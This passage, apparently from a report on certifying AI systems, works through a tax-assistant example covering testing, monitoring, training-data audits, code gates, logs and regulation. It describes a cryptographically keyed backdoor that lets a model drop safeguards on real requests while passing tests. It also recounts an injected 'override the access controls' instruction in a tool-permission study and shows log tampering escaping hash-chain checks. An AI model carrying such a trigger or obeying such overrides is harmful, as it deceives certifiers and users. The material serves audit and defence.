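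It also assumes random sampling, and a tester who chooses requests deliberately can do much better. A certifier who thinks to test attachments will find the fault with her first spreadsheet. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who choose each request based on earlier replies, and gives a bound of (ε*L* / 4) · (1 − *m*ε). In the spreadsheet example, this is less than 0.002 percentage points. The bound is so small because the proof places the trigger at random among all possible requests, and such a trigger is on average as rare in use as in tests.

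Srivastava uses cryptography to design a trigger that even a clever tester cannot find. In the tax assistant's case, the company's app could attach a code, calculated with a secret key, to every real request, and the model could drop its safeguards whenever the code is valid. The trigger would then be present in all real requests and practically no test requests. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key cannot produce a valid code in a feasible amount of time. This requires a dishonest company, and it works only if the tester never obtains a real request with its code attached.

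Srivastava analyses probes as an alternative, but they can require very large samples. If a probe detects 90% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the theorem requires about 1.5 million real requests, and as many test requests, to estimate the harm to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A certifier who can draw real requests and judge the replies can reach the same precision without a probe, using only about 18,400 requests.

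### Testing on real requests and watching after release

Testing on real requests is the most direct way to deal with a rare trigger. If 40% of the certifier's sample had spreadsheets, as in real use, six requests would give her a 95% chance of including at least one spreadsheet.

She can obtain such a sample in three ways. She can replay last season's requests to the system under test. She can send her own requests through ordinary customer accounts, as inspectors do when they visit a shop unannounced. Or she can randomly sample the requests that customers sent and judge the replies they received.

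Replaying requests is safe, since no customer sees the answers, but it works poorly for long conversations. If the assistant's answer differs from the recorded one, the customer's next message may no longer make sense. The dates will also be old, which could reveal the test. And if the company removes names and account numbers for privacy, it may remove the trigger as well.

Undercover requests also help the certifier test the same system that customers use. But the certifier still has to write them, and a new account that asks for fake invoices on its first day looks suspicious to a model as well as to a person.

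Judging delivered replies avoids both problems. The requests are genuine, and the replies come from whatever model, filter and temperature the company used that day. An upper confidence bound from a sample of these replies covers the service as it ran, even if the company secretly changed the model halfway through the season. But the certifier has to be sure that the company shows her everything, because it could remove embarrassing conversations from the files before she draws the sample. She also learns about failures only after they have reached customers, and the bound does not apply to next season.

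Monitoring after release repeats this sampling for as long as the service runs. How soon it detects a problem depends on how many replies people can judge. Suppose lawyers review 50 replies to unlawful requests each week, and an update raises the failure rate to 2%. They need to review 149 replies, which takes about three weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If users send 5,000 unlawful requests a week, the assistant will have answered about 300 of them by then. A software judge can check every reply and react sooner, but it will still miss the kinds of failure it missed before release.

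Monitoring cannot detect a failure before something triggers it. If an assistant mishandles a form that taxpayers file only in April, the error will not show up in monitoring before then. The certifier can reduce this risk by testing April's forms in the autumn, but only if she thinks to include them.

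## Conditions about training data

Some customers may worry less about the assistant's replies than about whether the developer trained the model on their tax returns. The developer's claim that it did not is about the past, so a sample of this season's replies can't settle it. A reply can sometimes refute the claim but can hardly ever confirm it, because models learn from far more text than they can repeat.

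### Text that a model can recite

Training adjusts a model's weights so that each training text becomes slightly more probable. For some texts, often those that occur many times in the data, the effect is so strong that the model can reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when they get the model to output the text.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, which is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities:

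*p* = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*₅₀

Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the product is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same test on a book that came out after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 1 in 10¹⁵.

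A long, distinctive match is therefore strong evidence of training. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) estimate the chance of a coincidental match as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. If the certifier tries 1,000 prompts and one of them produces a customer's nine-digit tax number, that chance is about one in a million.

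She still has to rule out other explanations. The assistant may have looked the number up in the company's files, so she should test the model without access to them. The matching text may also be the form's printed wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched an open model's training data for memorized passages and found many software licences and other boilerplate. Or the text may have reached the model by another route. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still recite parts of one they tested, but these were quotations from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

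Short matches are much weaker evidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and criticizes a study that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. That study counted five-word matches, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Cooper objects that a phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by chance and that the study did not use unseen books as a control. The longest matches, of hundreds of words, do look genuine to Cooper. Cooper published the criticism because would-be plaintiffs wanted to cite the study's headline figures in copyright cases.

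Failure to extract a text is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. With a threshold of 1% for *p*, Cooper and colleagues could extract 91% of the first book but only 0.4% of the second. Across the whole collection containing them, the model had memorized about 0.6% of passages. If a certifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a passage, and 0.6% of the passages used in training can be extracted, a failed attempt lowers her estimate to 49.8%.

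Recitation is even harder to interpret in chat models, because their later training and safeguards discourage it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) nevertheless recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. A chat model that refuses to recite a tax return may therefore still have been trained on it.

### Membership inference and its false alarms

Membership inference uses subtler evidence to guess whether a text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the text and guesses that the text was included if the probability exceeds a threshold. But a model may assign a high probability to a text only because it resembles thousands of others. To interpret the result, the certifier needs the false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a text that the developer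 had left out of the training data.

Strictly, she would have to retrain the model without the return many times and count how often the test still flagged the return. Zhang and colleagues point out that people outside the company can't do this for a large commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact training method and couldn't afford the computation.

Testers have therefore tried texts that were certainly not in the training data, usually because they were written after training ended. But such texts differ in other ways too. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that only counted words and never consulted the model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles with a 5% false-positive rate, beating the best membership test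 on WikiMIA. This year's tax returns would likewise differ from last year's in their dates, forms and allowances.

Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from open models whose developers had shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They took one checkpoint and compared texts already used to train it with texts used only later. Word-counting classifiers could no longer tell the two groups apart, and none of six published membership tests did significantly better than chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

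Another way to test whether a model was trained on a published text is to compare the text with unpublished alternatives that the author might equally well have chosen. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because other people have written so much about him. This is less of a problem for texts that few people quote, such as tax returns.

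In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues published *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had been trained on. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before training, they matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the data. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it shows how the model would have turned out without them.

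Even with this ideal comparison, a single exposure was hard to detect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the main test flagged 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once. If 1 in 500 suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. Tests without a comparison model did even worse.

The false alarms occurred because training the model on some papers from the site arXiv also made the arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had left out more probable. The average log-probability per token of the omitted papers rose by 0.042, and including a paper in training added only another 0.023. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that an accused company could discredit an auditor by showing how often her test flags texts that are merely similar to the training data.

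The test did better on some documents. With a separate threshold for each source, it caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Tax returns are short and formulaic like the posts, so they may be among the easier cases. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) also reports success against models with up to a billion parameters, but the attacks required training many comparison models.

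Training on a group of documents is much easier to detect than training on a single one, because individual variation averages out. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 when the comparison model came from a run with the data in a different order, and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before the final stage. A certifier could use such a test if the developer had withheld a random half of the returns and could supply a closely matched model, but a developer that says it used no returns would have had no reason to do this.

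### Markers planted before training

The certifier can create her own valid comparison if she acts before training starts. She makes 10,000 random strings, picks one at random as the marker and hides it in a file that the developer has promised not to use. After training, she ranks all 10,000 strings by the probability the model assigns to them. If the marker is among the top ten, she concludes that the developer used the file.

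Zhang and colleagues prove that this test has a known false-positive rate. If the developer never used the file, the model is independent of the lottery, so each string on the list was equally likely to be the chosen one. With *N* strings on the list, the probability that the chosen one ranks among the top *k* is therefore at most

*k* / *N*

which is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, in this case. The proof requires that the marker not spread to other documents, so it should be a meaningless string that nobody will quote. To rank the strings, the certifier also needs the model's token probabilities.

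A marker that the model saw only once may leave too faint a trace to detect. In the experiment on OLMo 2, the share of arXiv papers detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, although the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs. The certifier should therefore plant several copies, but developers often remove duplicates from their data, and a dishonest developer could search for odd strings and delete them.

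She can make a clean result more informative by planting similar markers in files that the developer openly trains on. If she plants 20 and the test detects them all, she can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of such markers. Finding none in the returns is then some evidence that the developer did not train on them, provided that the developer processes both kinds of file in the same way. This is one of the few ways to show from a model's behaviour that something was left out, but it does not work for a model that already exists.

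Watermarks are another kind of planted signal. The owner of a text uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and writes with slightly more words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect it when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. This method could suit a news publisher, but it wouldn't work for the figures in a tax return because they can't be reworded.

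### Fairly Trained and the company's word

Certifiers of existing models rely mainly on what the company tells them. Ed Newton-Rex launched the nonprofit Fairly Trained in January 2024 after resigning from the image-generation company Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. Fairly Trained certifies generative models whose developers had permission to use their training data, and excludes models that rely on "fair use", the American exception to copyright.

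Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the training data to fall into one of four categories:

- The developer obtained it under a contract with someone who held the necessary rights.
- It has an open licence that suits the use.
- It is in the public domain worldwide.
- The developer owns it.

The same rule applies to any outside model in the product and to any model that generated artificial training data. The company must also have robust processes for checking the rights to its data and recording what it used in each training run.

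This claim covers all the training data, so it is more useful than a denial about one item. If the list of sources is complete and the tax returns are not on it, the developer did not use them. But Fairly Trained cannot independently verify that the list is complete. The developer answers written questions and pays a fee, and Fairly Trained reviews the answers, sometimes asks for more, and re-evaluates the certificate every year. In an early 2024 Scientific American interview, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex called much of this "trust-based" and said, "We don't come in and dive into your systems."

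Fairly Trained would therefore probably not notice if an employee added a scraped dataset without recording it, or if a supplier sold rights it didn't have. Between annual reviews, it expects companies to report any change in their practices that would disqualify them, though it can also withdraw a certificate if it learns new information. The largest companies pay $6,500 in the first year, which wouldn't cover much inspection.

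Newton-Rex defended the questionnaire as enough, for now, to separate companies that train with licences from those that train without them, because the latter are open about it. That was reasonable when a company had little to gain by lying. It becomes less reasonable as buyers start to demand the certificate, or as courts make it expensive to admit to unlicensed training.

A certificate can also mislead when it covers only part of a system. An image generator may combine three models with different training data, and a company can have just one of them certified. Since August 2024, Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* has required such a company to tell users which parts the certificate covers. The tax company would have a similar problem if it had adapted a rented model. It could document its own adaptation in full and still know nothing about the original developer's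 training data.

### Proofs of training

A certifier can check a developer's claim about training data against a detailed training record. The developer hashes every training file before training and logs the order of the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. The certifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the training on the logged data and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues could rebuild the institute's data order because the institute had released this kind of information.

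Spot checks can easily miss a small addition to the training data. The final stage of OLMo 2's training divides into 24 stretches. If a developer had added the returns to only one of them, the certifier would have to repeat 23 to have at least a 95% chance of checking the right one. Repeated runs on different hardware also rarely give identical weights, so she has to accept small differences, and the effect of a few extra documents could be small enough to pass.

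A cryptographic proof could cover every step of a training run without revealing the data, and secure hardware could sign a record of the run. However, the computation needed for a proof is a serious obstacle. With the overhead of Solberg's system for replies, which is at least 41-fold, a one-month training run would take more than three years to prove on the same machines.

Even a perfect proof covers only the training that happened after its starting point. The final stage of OLMo 2's training used 50 billion tokens, and a proof of that stage would not cover the roughly 4 trillion tokens used before it.

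The certifier also has to search the proven data for the returns. Comparing hashes of whole files would miss a return if even one character had changed. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for any run of 40 words that also appeared in their test documents, and had to replace 156 documents they had expected to be new. They note that the search could have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps. A summary of a customer's return could also go unnoticed, although it might reveal just as much about the customer.

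### Claims that a developer has removed data

If the developer did use the returns, customers may ask it to remove them from the model. Deleting the files doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to train a new model without the returns or alter the existing one, which researchers call unlearning. In either case, the certifier cannot infer much if the model doesn't reproduce a return, because a model can retain text that it no longer reproduces. Cooper describes experiments in which further training on other texts led ChatGPT to reproduce news articles that it normally would not.

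A faint trace is not a reliable guide either, because it could mean that the returns were successfully removed or only that the model was trained on them early. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in their training run had lost about four-fifths of their measurable effect by the end, although nobody had tried to remove them. But 89% of the remaining average effect survived the later training that turns the model into a chat assistant.

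Reciting a text doesn't prove that removal failed, either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-copies elsewhere in the data, some shared shorter fragments with other texts, and some followed a pattern that the model could continue, such as counting.

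When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. They then showed that a developer could exploit the difference by constructing training data that shares no run of words of the chosen length with a text but still teaches a model to complete it. A certificate of removal therefore has to define what counts as a copy and state which files the developer deleted.

The most convincing evidence is a record of retraining. If the returns entered the model only when the tax company adapted it, the company can go back to a checkpoint from before then, check its hash, and repeat the adaptation without the returns. The certifier can search the new data for the returns and repeat some of the training herself. If the returns were in the original developer's data, the developer would have to retrain the whole model, which it is unlikely to do for one group of taxpayers.

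## Certifying a single answer, and enforcing the condition with code outside the model

A taxpayer has asked the assistant about her home office and wants to know whether its reply is right. She can't see the weights, the logs or the training record.

A low failure rate, like the 95% refusal rate, can't certify a single case. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested AI systems on 100 invented cases under a simplified part of American tax law. The system with the lowest expected cost of errors calculated the exact tax in 86 cases, got 9 wrong and declined to answer 5. About 9% of the answers it gave were wrong, and a user can't tell from that figure whether her own answer is one of them.

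A test with no wrong answers doesn't certify a single answer either. In another test, GPT-4.1 solved each case in two different ways, and the system answered only when the results matched. None of its 47 answers was wrong, but the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still about 6%, and the other 53 cases got no answer.

### Conditions that anyone can check on the answer

Some conditions concern only the text of the answer, so the taxpayer can check them without seeing the model or trusting the company. The simplest of these conditions concern format. If the assistant produces a file for electronic filing, a small program can check whether it has every required field.

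Quotations are nearly as easy to check. If the assistant quotes a tax ruling, a text search shows whether the words are there. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search on passages that three language models quoted from documents they had been given. Depending on the model, 4%, 7% or 15% of the quotations were not in the documents. A quotation that passes the search is genuine, but it may come from a ruling about a different deduction.

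*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a stricter program for official decision records. The program rejects any claim that lacks a link to an approved source, unless the draft marks the claim as an assumption for a person to approve. Moghaddam stresses that a link to a source doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct.

A formal proof can establish more. In the system that Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built for questions about tables, a language model works with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs:

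1. The model translates the question into a formal statement.
2. Ordinary software looks up the relevant figures and records each lookup.
3. The model proposes a proof that the answer follows from those figures.
4. If Lean accepts the proof, the system marks the answer "verified". Otherwise it abstains.

Anyone can recheck the proof file later without running the model, so it doesn't matter how opaque the model is. With formal statements prepared in advance, the system got all 120 test questions right, while the same model with the same lookup tools but no proofs got 114. When the model had to write the formal statements itself, it wrote the wrong one for 3.3% of the questions, or 1.7% with a stronger model. Lean can't catch this error, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. A proof could show that the taxpayer's receipts add up to $1,200, but not that they are genuine.

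Other conditions can't be checked by reading the reply. "You can deduct this" doesn't show whether the assistant considered lawfulness or ignored the taxpayer's nationality. The company could test whether it ignored her nationality by removing that detail from the input and repeating the run with the same random draws. The taxpayer can't fix the draws, so if she asks again without it and gets a different reply, the cause may be her nationality or chance.

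### Moving the decision into ordinary code

A gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks an input, an output or an action. A certifier can read the gate's code, test each branch and check its log. If the company only instructs the model to follow a rule, she has to find out whether the model complies. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, and recommends hard mechanisms wherever the rule is concrete enough.

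One such mechanism, constrained decoding, acts while the model is writing. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the permitted tokens. Suppose the next item must be a number, and the model gives 70% to a quotation mark, 20% to "4" and 10% to "5". After the rescaling, the quotation mark has no chance, "4" has 67% and "5" has 33%.

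The software does this whatever the prompt says, so a certifier who checks the implementation can establish the format for every permitted input. In the comparisons in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026), only one method produced valid syntax every time in every setting. *TruncProof* (2026) addresses a different fault, in which the reply reaches its length limit before the closing brackets. A company can guard against both faults by checking each finished reply and withholding it if it is invalid. The certificate can then state that every reply the service released had the required format.

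Enforcing an output format can't certify that the contents are right. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models each produced invalid output on either one or three tasks. With constraints, none did. But on a task that required a web search and an email, one model requested only the search, which the format allowed, and another requested both, with an email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

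The tax company could likewise require the model to fill in a field called "lawful" with "yes" or "no". That would guarantee an answer, but the answer could be wrong. The model would also have no way to mark a case as undetermined unless the format included a third option.

### Permission checks on actions

An assistant that can also issue invoices or file returns does so by calling other programs, known as tools. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) tested whether models respect limits on which tools they may use. In each of 200 tasks, the most useful tool was forbidden. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told a data-analysis agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

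The prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade all others. The three models still chose a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of the tasks, though they had to call some tool, which may have raised these rates. Uppala then placed a gate between the models and the tools. It removed forbidden tools from the list that the model received, and also checked each call before passing it on. The rate fell to zero for all three models, which was guaranteed because the gate doesn't pass on forbidden calls.

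That guarantee holds only if the service that identifies each agent is trustworthy, the register of tools is correct, and no permitted tool can hand the work to another agent with wider permissions. The gate's position also matters. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it determines which operations the gate can detect and block. A certifier can state that no call reached the invoicing tool through this gate without permission, but the assistant could still type a fake invoice into the chat.

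### A gate that decides what is lawful

Startari proposes a gate that checks for lawfulness. Before the model replies, a separate module queries a formal database of legal rules and blocks the reply if the result is "false" rather than "true". Startari expects this to add 5–10% to the response time and accepts that somebody must keep the rules up to date.

Such a module would largely meet Startari's demand for evidence of an inner evaluation. The system would evaluate a condition before every reply and act on the result, and the certifier could confirm this from the code and the log without interpreting the model's activations. The mechanism claim would then be true of the whole system, though not of the language model inside it, and only for the condition as the programmers wrote it.

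The weak point is the step before the query, which has to turn a user's request into facts that the rules in the database can use. For example, the database may contain the rule that an invoice must describe work that took place. If a user writes, "Can you write up the March job for my brother-in-law's firm?", this step has to establish whether there was a March job. Startari concedes that a mismatch between formal rules and ordinary language may block some lawful requests. It could equally let unlawful ones through.

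Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, measured the errors at this step. Experts had already written the tax rules in Prolog, the logic language that Startari exempts from the theorem. Twelve language models only had to translate each case into facts, and a Prolog program applied the rules. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of correct tax calculations from 10% to 82%. But across the twelve models, the final answer was right for only 81–87% of yes-or-no questions about the law and 72–88% of tax calculations. The rules were sound, so the errors must have come mainly from the translation. Newer models probably translate better, but a mistranslated fact can still make the final answer wrong.

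*ActGov* (2026), a gate for AI agents, limits the model's role further. Fixed rules decide whether an action may go ahead, and a language model only classifies certain facts, such as whether a value came from the user or from an untrusted email. A certifier can test these classifications more easily than general judgments about lawfulness, but the model can still get them wrong.

She may therefore certify that the gate applied a named version of the rules to the recorded facts and released a reply only when the result was "lawful", but this does not allow her to certify that the request was lawful.

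The company can make the certificate more useful by choosing a condition that code can fully enforce. For instance, the invoicing tool could run only after the user has ticked a box declaring that the work was done. A fraudster can tick the box falsely, but the certifier can establish that the tool never issues an invoice without a declaration.

Recorded facts also help the taxpayer check her one answer. Jurayj and colleagues note that people can inspect a logic program's reasoning afterwards and know that it led to the result. If the system recorded two children and she has three, she can see the mistake without knowing any tax law.

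### What a log must contain

If the taxpayer disputes the reply months later, an auditor will need a record of it. Moghaddam requires the versions of the model and prompt, the retrieved sources and any human edits. For the tax assistant, a fuller record would contain the following:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Digital fingerprints of the weights, instructions and filters | Identifying the version that replied |
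| The whole conversation, with any documents and tool results | Reconstructing the full input |
| Temperature, other settings, random seed, and details of the server | Repeating the draws under similar conditions |
| The facts given to the gate, the version of its rules, and its decision | Rerunning the gate |
| The exact reply, the time, and any human approval or edit | Comparing the record with the taxpayer's copy |
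| A signature, and a hash of the previous entry | Detecting later changes |

Given the same facts and rules, a well-written gate will make the same decision, but the language model may give a different reply, even with the same seed. The seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities that the software compares them with. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that these probabilities can change with how the server batches requests.

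*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such changes are largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the first token of a refusal had a probability of 0.6000, and the software chose it because the random number, 0.59995, was below that. If the token's probability is 0.5999 in a rerun, the same random number selects a different token, and the rest of the reply may change too.

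Engineers can prevent this with special code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites an experiment in which such code made 1,000 runs of a small Qwen model identical but reduced the server's output by about 61.5%. An auditor who has the weights can avoid the problem with less computation by feeding the logged reply back through the model. At each token, she checks whether the logged random number would have selected it, allowing for small rounding differences. Because the model is given the logged tokens, one borderline token doesn't affect the check of the next.

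If the company rents its model, it may have less to record. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets customers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes behind the same model name. If the fingerprint has changed, the rerun may not use the same system.

### What a signed log cannot prove

A signature shows who supplied an entry, and a chain of hashes can expose later changes if an outsider holds a copy of an earlier hash. Neither shows that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made the software that runs a coding agent omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28. None of the 16 agent-building frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

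Omissions also happen by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified agent called SWE-agent rejected replies from the model, and the logs looked complete even though they included neither the replies nor the rejections.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't show whether a company left an invoice out of its log. Suppose users made a declaration before every invoice in the log last March, but the assistant may also have issued an invoice without one, which the company omitted. The log would be identical in either case, and every signature would be valid, so a certifier who relies on that log alone can't certify that every invoice had a declaration. Refuting the claim is easier because it takes only one authentic invoice and a complete register of declarations that doesn't cover it.

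To support the claim, she needs a second record from someone outside the company's control. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record of the messages between agent and model and compared it with the agent's log. In the main test, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tax company's model provider could keep such a record. If the provider counted 10,412 requests in March and the company's log shows 10,409, the log is missing three requests.

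A taxpayer who disputes a single answer can prove what the service told her without a complete log, provided the service signs each reply and sends her a copy. She can do this even if the company deletes its own entry, but her copy doesn't show what the service told others. Similarly, *Notarized Agents* (2026) notes that signed receipts for agents' actions remain verifiable but don't reveal whether other receipts are missing.

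Even a complete log doesn't show that the recorded facts were true or that the model considered the law. Zhao adds that a recorded approval doesn't show what the approver understood. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require certain high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

### "Undetermined" as an answer

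*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026), first posted in March, proposes certificates that each set out the grounds for a single answer. On matters such as law, health and public policy, an AI system could assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined" and give the reason.

Jülich argues that reliability isn't enough, because it is a property of a class of answers and gives the reader nothing to dispute in a particular one. People can hold a journalist to account for a mistake, but there may be nobody to hold to account for a chatbot's answer. A reliabilist could reply that the reader may still be justified in believing the answer. That is compatible with the proposal, which restricts what a machine may present to the public as settled.

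In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary was corrupt in awarding oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit of at least $500,000. The records value the benefit at between $300,000 and $800,000, and nothing yet links the payments to the leases, so the chatbot answers "Undetermined". Later documents revise the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, and a congressional committee finds that the payments bought favourable terms. The chatbot may then assert that the secretary was corrupt, though the citizen can still ask who chose the $500,000 threshold. To deny corruption, the chatbot would need more than a lack of proof; it would need evidence that excludes every way of meeting the standard.

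Jülich also proves that a system can't always avoid the third answer. A system that gave a correct certificate for "yes" or "no" in every case would itself be a method of settling every case with evidence. Where no such method exists, the system must sometimes abstain, give unsupported verdicts or exclude the hard cases from its scope.

The main difficulty is first identifying which claim a sentence makes. "You should be fine with the home office" might mean that the deduction is lawful or only that an audit is unlikely, and each meaning needs different evidence. Jülich doesn't solve this problem for free conversation and suggests that early versions use templates or fixed formats. That would suit a tool that answers "deductible", "not deductible" or "undetermined" better than a chatbot, which can also convey a verdict through a hint or a choice of emphasis.

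Abstaining also has consequences. Jülich gives the example of a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline even if its system answers "Undetermined". People with poor records would receive that answer more often.

When someone asks the tax assistant for an invoice, it usually has no evidence about whether the work took place, so the result would usually be "Undetermined" for both honest users and fraudsters. If the company refuses these requests, the assistant will turn away most of the honest users. If the company allows them, a fraudster only has to avoid admitting the fraud to get an invoice.

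## What regulators and auditors certify today, and how to word a certificate

The tax company could probably obtain a certificate within months, but the certificate would describe the company's procedures and contain no figure for how often the assistant answers unlawful requests. China sets pass marks for samples of a service's replies. The main regimes in Europe and the United States rely more on documents and on tests that developers design themselves.

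| Regime | Who attests | To what | On what evidence | Does anyone test outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certification body | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | Documents, records and interviews | The standard doesn't require the auditor to |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | The system meets the Act's requirements | A technical file and a quality-management system | The provider does, against thresholds it chooses |
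| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody issues a certificate | The developer documents the model | Its own records and evaluations | Developers of the most powerful models must |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | It has a published plan for catastrophic risks and follows it | Its own risk assessments | The developer does, for catastrophic risks |
| New York City's law on hiring tools | An independent auditor | How often the tool selects people from each group | Data on real or test candidates | Yes, but the law sets no pass mark |

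### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies, rather than ISO, carry out the audits, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those bodies.

According to CEPA, a policy research centre, the holders include Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude. Some certificates cover only part of a company's AI operations, so a buyer should read a certificate's scope before relying on it.

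Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development as well as products. They object that the standard checks whether processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are building. This matters more now that AI writes most of the new code at the leading companies. They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If those people couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. The tax certifier could do the same on a small scale by asking an engineer to explain what each filter blocks.

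### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it does alone for most of the uses on the Act's list. The provider checks its own quality management and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Outside organizations called notified bodies take part mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. The CE mark on a hiring tool is therefore usually based on what ISO/IEC call a declaration, although a buyer might mistake it for certification.

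The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so two companies could declare conformity with very different failure rates.

Providers that follow a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written to support the Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organize and document their quality controls. CEPA expects the presumption to follow once the European Commission formally recognizes the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company this presumption.

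The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted the same month, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one the tax company probably rents, have separate duties. They must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and can run its own evaluations, but nobody issues a certificate. The tax company would receive documentation about the model but no attestation that it refuses unlawful requests.

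A tax-help chatbot for the public is not on the high-risk list either. The company would mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine and mark the chatbot's text as machine-generated.

### California and New York

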